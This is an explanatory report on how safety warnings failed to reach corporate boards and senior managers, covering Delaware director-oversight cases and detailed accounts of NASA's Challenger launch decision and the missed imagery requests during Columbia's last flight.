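# Safety risks that did not reach boards and executives: cases from high-hazard industries and their bearing on AI developers

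## How safety information is supposed to reach the top

Organizations that run hazardous technology, such as refineries, aircraft makers and space agencies, rely on the people who handle the equipment to report problems to those with authority to stop the work. After many disasters, investigators have found that engineers, inspectors or operators knew of the danger while senior executives and directors did not, or said they did not. Well-documented cases include the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the door plug that blew out of another 737 MAX in 2024, and Theranos's unreliable blood tests.

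The pattern is old enough that safety bodies write guidance about it. Experts from industry and government, who drew up the OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) for an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, named missing or inadequate information for strategic decisions as a recurrent feature of past accidents. Process safety means the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, as opposed to the slips and falls that companies count under personal safety. Directors seem to spend little time on it. The CSB's *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*, which the US Chemical Safety Board wrote for offshore oil and gas companies, cites an industry report that put process safety among the least discussed topics at board meetings. (The report came from DuPont's consulting arm, which had safety advice to sell.)

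### What a board does, and what it cannot see

A board of directors oversees a company's management on behalf of its owners. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the state code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum* allows a board to manage the business itself or direct others who manage it. In any large company, the board appoints a chief executive, who runs the business day to day with the other executives, and the directors meet a few times a year to review the results.

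Very little of what a company does comes before its board. Allen (1996) wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that the law requires a board to authorize only the most significant acts: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the choice and pay of the chief executive. That list does not include a decision to run a worn pump for another month, even though such a decision may kill people.

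Non-executive directors also know less than the managers they oversee. The OECD acknowledges this in its 2023 principles of corporate governance and suggests giving such directors access to the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and outside advice at the company's expense. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report. It would be hard to find people willing to serve without that protection, but the arrangement leaves executives as the main source of information about their own performance.

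NASA, a government agency, has no board of this kind. Senior managers run it, and they depend on the levels below them in much the same way.

### The channels

Safety information is supposed to reach the top mainly through line management. An operator tells a supervisor, the supervisor tells the plant manager, and so on up. Each step is an escalation, meaning that someone passes a concern to a higher level because the lower level should not settle it alone. Every manager is also responsible for cost and schedule, and has to judge which of many worries deserve the boss's time, so companies add routes that bypass these managers.

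A safety department's specialists have no production targets and report through their own chief. Internal auditors check whether the company's procedures work in practice, and the OECD considers it good practice for them to report to an independent audit committee of the board. A board committee is a handful of directors with time to study one subject. Audit committees mostly deal with money, so some companies set up a separate committee for risk or safety. In offshore drilling, the CSB wants boards to go further and have at least one director trained to assess process-safety information and a board "champion" for the subject, with monthly safety briefings, quarterly reviews, site visits and real-time updates on incidents.

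Whistleblower lines let employees bypass their managers. The OECD says the audit or ethics committee should provide a contact point where employees can confidentially raise concerns about unethical or illegal behavior that might also compromise the financial statements. An engineer who believes a legal design is dangerous may not think this description covers their concern.

Outside regulators are the one channel that a company does not control, because they do their own inspections. But their findings usually go to managers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a Delaware ruling on an ice-cream maker, Strine (2019) noted that routine regulatory requirements are not typically directed at the board.

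A company can have nearly all of these and still leave its directors uninformed. *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006) describes the defenses against money laundering at AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches. AmSouth had a compliance department of nineteen professionals and a committee to oversee reports of suspicious activity. The responsible officer presented to the board every year, and the board's audit committee looked at the program every quarter. Even so, employees at a Tennessee branch opened accounts for the victims of a Ponzi scheme, at least one employee suspected something illegal, and the bank failed to file federally required reports on time. It paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The trial court concluded that information "was not reaching the board because of ineffective internal controls."

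### Five ways to end up uninformed

"The board did not know" can describe quite different events. Suppose a mechanic at a cable-car company finds a fraying cable.

1. No channel existed. The company has no procedure for taking a mechanic's findings beyond the workshop, so the matter stays there.
2. Someone stopped or softened the warning on the way. The mechanic writes "could snap", and the chief executive receives "normal wear, under review".
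3. The warning arrived, but leaders gave it no weight. "Could snap" stands on page 40 of the board's papers, and the directors go on to discuss ticket prices.
4. Leaders avoided it. The chief executive suspects that the cable is bad and puts off the inspection until the holiday season is over.
5. Someone deceived the leaders. The directors ask about the cable, and the head of the workshop shows them a forged certificate.

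Filtered reporting is the loss, softening or delay of unwelcome information as it passes up a hierarchy. It can happen without bad intent, since each person may only be shortening a document. Deliberate deception calls for a different remedy. If executives are deceiving the directors, more reports from them would only repeat the same story, so the directors need a source that those executives do not control.

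The directors who passed over page 40 literally had the information, but they belong on the list because they could later say, sincerely, that nobody had told them the cable was dangerous.

Some of the five are hard to tell apart from outside. A board that never asks for safety reports may have overlooked the subject or may have preferred not to hear about it, and the minutes will look the same either way. The difference matters legally because, under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a strongly suspected fact as having known it. The five can also occur together. For example, when a company has no formal channel, managers can choose what to tell the board, and they will tend to choose good news.

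### The duty of oversight

For a long time, Delaware judges required directors to do little to monitor their companies. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about employees who had broken antitrust law, the state's Supreme Court held that directors without cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". In Allen's paraphrase, the court found the directors "blamelessly unaware" of what their employees had done.

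Allen, who headed Delaware's business court, narrowed that holding in 1996. Caremark was a health-care company with some 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal prosecutors had charged it with paying doctors to refer patients, and its guilty plea and settlements cost about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that an adequate information and reporting system exists, which is known as the duty of oversight, or Caremark duty. He found that Caremark's directors had very probably met it, and he approved a settlement of modest promises about future supervision. He called the shareholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. He defended the high bar by arguing that a lower one would drive qualified people off boards, and he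 conceded that directors will sometimes be misled even when the system is rationally designed.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in the AmSouth case. As Holland set it out, directors are liable in either of two situations:

- they utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place;
- they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

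In both, the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Carelessness is not enough. A company's charter may shield its directors from damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for bad faith, so in practice the outcome often depends on what the directors knew about their own neglect. One way to prove bad faith is to show that directors ignored a red flag, a warning so clear that a court may treat ignoring it as bad faith. AmSouth's shareholders conceded that the board had seen no red flags, and they lost. Holland warned against equating "a bad outcome with bad faith".

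*Marchand v. Barnhill* strengthened the first branch somewhat. Blue Bell, a Texas company, made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products carried listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The rest of this account comes from a shareholder's complaint, which the court had to take as true when deciding whether the suit could go forward.

In July 2009, according to the complaint, federal food inspectors saw condensation dripping into cartons at the Texas plant and told the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Ten months later they found another drip there. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive samples on January 20 and 24, 2014, but the minutes of the board's January 29 meeting do not mention them. In April the directors heard about a favorable report from the state's environmental agency, and in September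 they heard that a sanitation audit "went well". On February 19, 2015, a company swab at the Texas plant tested positive, and the board met the same day without discussing listeria. The first recall came four days later. The directors first discussed the problem two days after the recall and left the response to management.

The lower court dismissed the suit. It reasoned that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and executives who regularly told the board about operations, so the shareholder was complaining that the controls had worked badly, not that there were none. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that the manual and the laboratory belonged to management, while the board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report to it on food safety and no schedule for discussing the subject. Directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to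 set up a reasonable board-level system for the company's central compliance risks, and food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell. The regular updates on operations did not meet this duty, because managers discuss some operational matter at every company's board meetings, and accepting that as enough would make the duty "a chimera".

Kruse chaired the board as well as running the company, a combination that the OECD advises against. According to the complaint, the directors voted to separate the two posts in February 2016, after the outbreak. Kruse threatened to resign, and all but two of the directors then voted to restore the combination, which suggests that the board depended on him.

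*Marchand* hardly changed the wording of the duty. Strine looked for a system at board level, not just somewhere in the company, and one that covered the risk most important to that business. He did not judge how well such a system has to work. He cited with approval a ruling that dismissed a suit against the directors of General Motors, whose customers had died. That suit failed because GM had a system for reporting risk to its board, and the shareholders merely thought it should have been better. Directors can therefore meet the duty with a committee and a schedule of meetings, even if little bad news reaches them. Later rulings on Boeing fit this reading. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), judges let a suit over the 737 MAX crashes proceed when the board had no safety committee, and dismissed a suit over the door plug after the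 board had created one.

### What "the board did not know" can mean

Directors say in their defense that nobody told them about the problem, and in Delaware this defense often succeeds. It protected the directors of Allis-Chalmers and AmSouth. It can succeed even when executives deliberately hid the facts. Strine cites an earlier case in which managers hid the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors.

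The shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors did not have to prove that they knew about the listeria, only that they had made no effort to be told. A shareholder who sues over an ignored red flag has to prove that the warning reached the directors. Safety reports to the board can therefore help directors defend against the first kind of suit but serve as evidence against them in the second, and directors' statements about what they knew need to be read with that in mind.

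When safety information fails to reach the board, accident investigators treat that failure as a cause of the accident. They want to know why the information didn't get there and what would have helped it do so, whether or not anyone is to blame. After the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended official guidance on what boards and executives should do to prevent major accidents. The offshore regulator declined to write it because it believed it lacked the legal authority, so the CSB published its own.

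Confusing these uses leads to mistakes. Strine's ruling let the shareholder gather evidence but did not establish what Blue Bell's directors knew. An investigator may show that a warning stopped two levels below the top without showing that anyone above acted in bad faith. NASA has no shareholders who could sue, so the inquiries into its two shuttle accidents treated ignorance at the top as a question of what caused them.

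## NASA before the Challenger launch, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, had argued that the joint might not seal in cold weather. The NASA officials with the final say over the launch did not hear of the argument until afterwards.

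Later accounts disagree about how much that ignorance mattered. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the June 1986 report by the presidential commission under William Rogers, says the deciders were unaware of the joint's recent history and of the engineers' objections. It calls it "highly unlikely" that officials who knew all the facts would have launched. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, published that October, instead blames years of poor technical judgment by people who had the information. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's own history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, argues that the Rogers commission misjudged the managers it criticized.

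### The joint

Thiokol shipped each booster in segments by rail to Florida, where crews stacked them. At each "field joint", where two segments met, a tongue on the rim of one slid into a groove on the rim of the other. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint, with putty in front of them to keep off the heat. The designers expected the gas pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

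In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a steel case with water and found that the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together, which widened the gap that the rings had to fill. A ring therefore had to move into place within a fraction of a second. Thiokol later estimated that the backup ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition but had only a slight chance of sealing after 330.

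Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, the next chapter of the same report, describes how Thiokol engineers measured this in 1985. They squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

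### The readiness review

Before each flight, NASA held a flight readiness review, in which four levels of management certified the hardware in turn:

- Level IV: the contractors, including Thiokol, certified their own parts in writing.
- Level III: project managers at the NASA centers reviewed those parts. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at Marshall, and his boss there was Stanley Reinartz.
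- Level II: Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, reviewed the whole vehicle.
- Level I: Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

A team of senior managers met again the day before launch and encouraged people to report new concerns right up to liftoff. The House Committee on Science and Technology called the procedure "exceptionally thorough".

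The presentations got shorter on the way up because each level had to hear from more projects than the one below. After 1983, Marshall also had to report fewer problems. NASA had begun to treat the shuttle as a routine transport system, and Level II told Marshall that it need not report problems in hardware for which Marshall alone was responsible. Marshall still had to report problems in parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. But according to *The Challenger Accident*, it sent Level II only one copy of its monthly list of open problems, addressed to a flight-control engineer.

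### How damage to the seals became acceptable

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a burned O-ring. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. Marshall blamed holes in the putty and did not bring up the damage at the next Level I review.

Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, had argued for years that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. Marshall accepted this in December 1982 and changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. Both ratings were for parts whose failure could kill the crew, but only 1R parts had a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so the program needed a waiver, which officials at Levels II and I signed in March 1983.

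NASA managers did not take the joint's new Criticality 1 rating as bad news. Glynn Lunney, who then held Aldrich's job, testified that he still expected both rings to work unless small errors in the size of the parts added up. Michael Weeks, who signed at Level I, said that people in the program considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". The new rating did little to make the joint stand out, since the shuttle had 748 Criticality 1 items.

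More rings burned on a flight in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 percent. Its deputy administrator, Hans Mark, accepted this margin at the Level I review but ordered a study of how the joints sealed. Marshall and Thiokol did not report back until August 1985.

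In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot got past the first ring in two field joints, and for the first time a backup ring showed heat damage. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that cold made this more likely, but they called the condition acceptable, partly because Florida had just had its worst temperature change on record. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. For the Level I review later in February, his project cut it to one page that did not mention temperature.

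This is a very clear case of filtered reporting, but the 18 pages ended with the same advice as the one page. A headquarters official who had read all 18 would have learned about the cold, and also that the specialists wanted to keep flying.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's central argument in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is that engineers and managers had come to accept the O-ring erosion together. She calls this normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no harm. Marshall's reporting later in 1985 fits her account well. A flight in November damaged O-rings in both nozzle joints, farther down the boosters, but in December Mulloy told headquarters that there had been no anomalies. He explained afterwards that everyone expected erosion by then, so it no longer counted as an anomaly.

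Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers panel, compared the process to Russian roulette because NASA relaxed its standards a little after each flight that returned safely. In a personal appendix to the report, he wrote that officials had acted as if they understood the erosion when they did not. The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed, and it also cited the appendix as showing that design engineers and senior managers gave widely different estimates of how likely the shuttle was to fail. At a hearing in March 1986, the committee had found similar disagreement among experts about the boosters.

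NASA did not try to settle such differences, because it avoided calculating probabilities of failure. Its chief engineer, Milton Silveira, testified that it had calculated one only once, when the Department of Energy needed a figure for flights carrying radioactive material. Senior managers therefore had a list of 748 parts, any of which could destroy the shuttle if it failed, but no estimate of which was most likely to do so.

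### The launch constraint

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a booster from an April flight and found the worst damage yet. In one nozzle joint the first ring had never sealed. Gas had eaten away 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the backup ring. In July Mulloy and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop all flights until somebody fixed the problem or showed that it would not recur. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row.

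Mulloy waived the launch constraint because Marshall and Thiokol believed that a weak leak test had let a faulty O-ring through, and they had raised the test pressure. He testified that a constraint only required him to "address" the problem at each readiness review. But the Rogers Commission could not find the constraint or its waivers in any of the review documents. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Level II, and neither Aldrich nor Moore had heard of this one.

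Challenger flew without even a waiver on record for the O-ring problem. In December 1985 Marshall's head of engineering wanted old problems closed, and Brian Russell of Thiokol drafted a request to close this one, although nobody had solved it. When Rogers later asked him why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23 Marshall's staff marked the problem closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so it did not come up as an open constraint in the last review before the launch.

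This was probably less serious than it looks. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that not knowing of the constraint had little practical effect, because the managers concerned did know about the erosion. In addition, the constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger failed at a field joint. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Rogers panel, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint too. He thought it was because erosion of the first ring was familiar and the ring had still sealed, whereas erosion of a backup ring was new and more serious.

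Aldrich described several other ways he might have learned of the problem. Headquarters and Marshall had discussed the joints all summer without going through his office. The budget for new casings also bypassed him. Each project had to send him its flight anomalies, but Marshall did not class erosion as an anomaly. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, in which divided work and layered reporting hide the full extent of a problem without anyone intending it.

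Headquarters got one fairly full account, on August 19, 1985, when managers from Marshall and Thiokol presented every known case of erosion. They called the lack of a good backup seal in the field joint "most critical" and advised NASA to keep flying during a redesign that would take 27 months. They did not mention the cold, and *The Challenger Accident* reports that Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperatures from the conclusions. The Rogers Commission still judged the briefing detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the commission's emphasis on officials who did not know, because headquarters had most of the history five months before the launch.

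Some engineers at Thiokol had not accepted the erosion. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, warned his vice president in July 1985 that a failure could kill people. In October Robert Ebeling, another engineer, opened a report on the understaffed repair effort with the word "HELP!" By December Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." According to *The Challenger Accident*, nobody at Marshall saw the engineers' memos.

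### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties at the launch pad the next morning. A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern, and its engineers in Utah decided that it was. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., they suggested waiting to launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, took this as a recommendation to delay and urged Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz testified that he had heard only questions that needed looking into.

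A longer teleconference between Utah, Marshall and the launch site in Florida began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly said that sealing the joint with a cold ring would be like shoving a brick into a crack when you needed a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

The evidence was thinner than the advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not put a number on the danger. The participants looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. After the accident the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights:

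| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

Four flights are not many, but the comparison would have been much harder to dismiss than Boisjoly's description of black grease. Neither Thiokol nor Marshall had made the comparison, so nobody could have passed on or withheld the best argument against the launch.

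George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning, but added that he would not launch against its advice. Mulloy objected to inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, at first stood by his engineers. He then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes.

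With the line muted, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again, until each saw that he was not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four vice presidents in the room decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of it. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation, and Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, but nobody answered.

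Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its motor was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail, and he couldn't. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. A month earlier, as *The Challenger Accident* points out, NASA had announced rules for bringing in a second supplier, so they had reason to worry about losing business. Marshall's managers denied applying pressure. They said they had questioned Thiokol as they would in any review and did not know the engineers still objected. They may well have been sincere, but a word as strong as "appalled" from a customer had the same effect on Lund as deliberate pressure.

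Some of Marshall's own people had doubts. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told his boss that he fully supported Thiokol's engineers and that it was too cold to launch. His boss did not pass this on, and Powers would not go over his head.

A member of the Rogers panel asked Reinartz, the next link in the launch chain, whether he had decided not to take the matter to Level II. "That is correct, sir," he said. Around 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships were to recover the used boosters and about ice on the launch pad. Mulloy testified that he had left out the O-rings because they were a Level III issue that his level had resolved, with no launch rule broken and no waiver needed. General Donald Kutyna, another panel member, was not persuaded and said that if he had just argued for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention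 it to the pilot.

At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. Lucas, who was outside the launch decision chain, also saw the fax in which Kilminster recommended going ahead. He did not tell Aldrich or Moore. He testified that it was not his reporting channel and that he understood the matter was closed.

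### Would telling them have stopped the launch?

The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Lucas said that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Both men said this weeks after seven people had died, when the danger looked far more obvious than it had on January 27.

The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have told Aldrich and Moore, but it found no evidence that this would have changed the outcome. Its best argument compares the O-rings with the ice on the launch pad. Aldrich knew that Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, had refused to give an unqualified go-ahead because of the ice, but he asked NASA's own technical managers and followed their advice to go ahead. He would have had even less reason to stop over the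 O-rings, because he would have had both Marshall's advice to launch and Thiokol's written approval. The committee also noted that Thiokol had raised no objection a few weeks earlier, when NASA tried to launch another shuttle with temperatures in the low forties.

Lucas's response supports the same conclusion. He was a senior official who heard a version of the warning before liftoff, and he did not pursue it because it was presented to him as settled. Aldrich would probably have heard the same version if he had been told at 11:30 p.m.

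The Rogers Commission's argument is stronger if we suppose that Reinartz had called earlier. Lovingood wanted him to alert Aldrich at about 6:30 p.m., when Thiokol favored waiting, the question was still open, and a delay of a few hours might have seemed minor. Aldrich could then have joined the teleconference and heard Boisjoly directly. Nobody can know what he would have done, but the Commission's view that a launch would have been "highly unlikely" seems too strong, and the committee's finding seems to consider only what Aldrich would have heard after Thiokol reversed its position.

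*The Challenger Accident* rejects what it calls the "bad communication" thesis. It argues that Marshall's managers had studied the joint, believed it was safe and reported that belief upward, so they could not have predicted the accident. It attributes their omissions to confidence, not to a conspiracy to hide problems. This NASA publication relies heavily on the managers' own testimony, but it calls their engineering weak. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which had reason to be careful because it had authorized the shuttle's funding, also found no sign that middle managers suppressed anything they considered significant.

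The Marshall managers' confidence helps explain why they did not report the problem, but it is less of an excuse, because NASA required Marshall to report problems with Criticality 1 parts whether or not it was worried about them. Such a rule is most useful when the people closest to a problem are confident but wrong.

NASA's senior managers had therefore been told about some of the problems but not others. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the launch constraint, the effect of cold on the rings, or Thiokol's objections that night. Not knowing about the constraint probably mattered little. Hearing about the other two might have mattered if it had happened while Thiokol still opposed the launch. Senior managers had been told about the erosion and the missing backup. Readiness reviews had covered the erosion, officials at both levels had signed the 1983 waiver, and headquarters had heard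 a detailed briefing in August 1985. Each time, the specialists had also said that it was safe to fly.

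## NASA during Columbia's last flight, 2003

NASA lost a second space shuttle on February 1, 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. About 81 seconds after launch on January 16, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas burned through the damaged area during re-entry. Columbia's engineers had sixteen days to find out what the foam had done, compared with the one evening Thiokol's engineers had to argue against launching Challenger. During those sixteen days, there were three requests for pictures of the wing.

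The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed events during the flight from emails, logs and interviews in *Decision-making during the flight*, a section of its *Report Volume I* (2003). Senior shuttle managers had known about the foam strike since the day after launch, but they never got images of the damage and had little idea how unsure the analysts were.

### The strike

On January 17, engineers reviewing the launch films noticed the foam strike. None of the cameras showed exactly where the foam had hit. One had failed to keep the shuttle in view, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Boeing analysts estimated that the foam was about 20 inches long and had hit the wing at roughly 500 miles per hour, and their estimates later proved remarkably accurate.

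Where the foam struck mattered because the wing had two kinds of heat protection. Tiles covered the underside, and reinforced carbon-carbon panels formed the front edge. Shuttle managers believed that foam could not damage these panels. The tank had shed foam on earlier flights, and a recent readiness review had accepted the foam loss as a known risk, much as NASA had accepted O-ring erosion. By the afternoon of January 17, before anyone had analyzed the strike, managers had indicated that they saw no safety issue and that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's analysts worked through the weekend anyway.

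NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, co-chaired by Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, the company that ran most shuttle operations. Under NASA's procedures, this group should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place in the shuttle program. Nobody gave it that status, so no manager directed its work, although it had a deadline of January 24. The Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, had authority over the flight. NASA's rules required it to meet daily, but it met five times in sixteen days.

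### Three requests for pictures

The US military had equipment that could photograph a shuttle in orbit. Three people asked for its help, each by a different route.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing launch films | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | On January 22 Hale asked a military representative to start planning, and Ham stopped it |
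| January 21 | Bob White of United Space Alliance, for his employees on the Debris Assessment Team | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at Johnson Space Center | Austin asked a military office what a request would involve, an officer there began work on it, and Ham stopped it |
| January 21 | Rocha, for the whole Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, a manager in Rocha's own engineering department | On January 22 Shack replied that the managers responsible for the orbiter were not asking for outside help |

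Imagery requests were officially supposed to go through the Mission Management Team to a flight dynamics officer in Mission Control, but all three bypassed that route. Rocha's team sent its request through his department, largely because the mission's managers had taken so little part in the team's work. As a result, shuttle managers thought the imagery was something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

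On the morning of January 22, Austin told Ham about the calls to the military. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of when NASA made it. Ham later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted pictures. The team believed she had turned down its request, but she had been responding at least partly to Hale's.

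Ham also worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its science experiments, and she and other managers doubted the images would be sharp enough. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp they would be, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

The investigators also counted eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage:

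1. On January 19 Rocha asked by email whether anyone had arranged for the crew to inspect the wing. He got no answer.
2. An astronaut had filmed the fuel tank as it fell away, but nobody asked him for the rest of his footage, which might have shown where foam was missing.
3. On January 21 a speaker mentioned the strike at a meeting between NASA headquarters and the government's mapping and imagery agency. Those present discussed a possible request but did nothing.
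4. Hale took five days to act on Page's request, and then called a military representative who did not handle such requests.
5. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised the question of pictures with a safety official at Johnson, who had been told that the strike was within past experience.
6. Card also raised it with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, who deferred to the shuttle managers.
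7. On January 23 Barbara Conte of Mission Operations offered to pursue a request for Rocha. He declined because he thought the same managers would have to approve it. She raised it with a flight director anyway, who learned that the program was not interested and called it "a dead issue".
8. On January 29 William Readdy, the head of space flight at headquarters, accepted a military offer of pictures, but only at low priority. The military never took any.

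Readdy held the post that Jesse Moore had held before the Challenger launch. Unlike Moore, he knew about the problem in time to ask questions. He gave the pictures low priority because the Mission Management Team had already concluded that the foam was no danger. William Lucas gave a similar explanation for his silence in 1986.

### Having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe

A manager at United Space Alliance told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The analysts wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they could not show a mandatory need without first showing that the damage was bad. When investigators later asked team members what "mandatory need" meant, most shrugged.

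NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had instead required engineers to prove that it was unsafe, as the Rogers Commission had found in the Challenger case. The effect was arguably worse in 2003, because Columbia's engineers knew how to get the data they lacked and their managers would not let them get it.

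Rocha wrote an email on January 22 calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he mentioned the NASA posters that told employees to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day his team discussed adding a slide about the pictures to its briefing but dropped the idea. Team members told investigators that people who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from peers and managers.

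Managers relied instead on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they regarded as an expert on heat protection, who told them that the foam had at most caused damage that could be repaired after landing. He knew the tiles well but was not an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody asked whether he was. When Boeing's analysts asked him why they were working so hard if managers saw no danger, he said they were new and would learn from the exercise.

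Managers recognized that foam could be dangerous. On January 22 Ham asked whether they could say that foam was too light ever to endanger the shuttle. Austin's reply began with "NO", and he listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Even Schomburg wrote that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the skin and destroy the vehicle. On January 21 Ham had called the case for flying after an earlier foam loss "lousy". The investigators thought she was mostly worried about the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if that case did not hold up. Headquarters was determined to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and the schedule had no slack left.

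### How the uncertainty dropped out

The Debris Assessment Team estimated the damage with Crater, a Boeing formula for how deeply debris would penetrate a tile. Boeing had calibrated it with pieces of about three cubic inches. The team believed the foam might be 640 times that size, and investigators later estimated 400 times. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this analysis. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's tougher inner layer.

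The engineers had a similar formula for the carbon panels, based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at any angle above 15 degrees, and in the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. As with the first formula, the engineers discounted the prediction. They reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and judged that it would not penetrate the panel at angles up to 21 degrees.

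The team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, at 7 a.m. on January 24. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The slides covered the method and five possible cases of damage, and the team stressed that it did not know where the foam had struck and was using Crater far outside its tested range. But the briefing dealt mainly with tiles. It left out the weak reasoning about the carbon panels, and no manager asked about it, although those present knew that the foam might have hit a panel.

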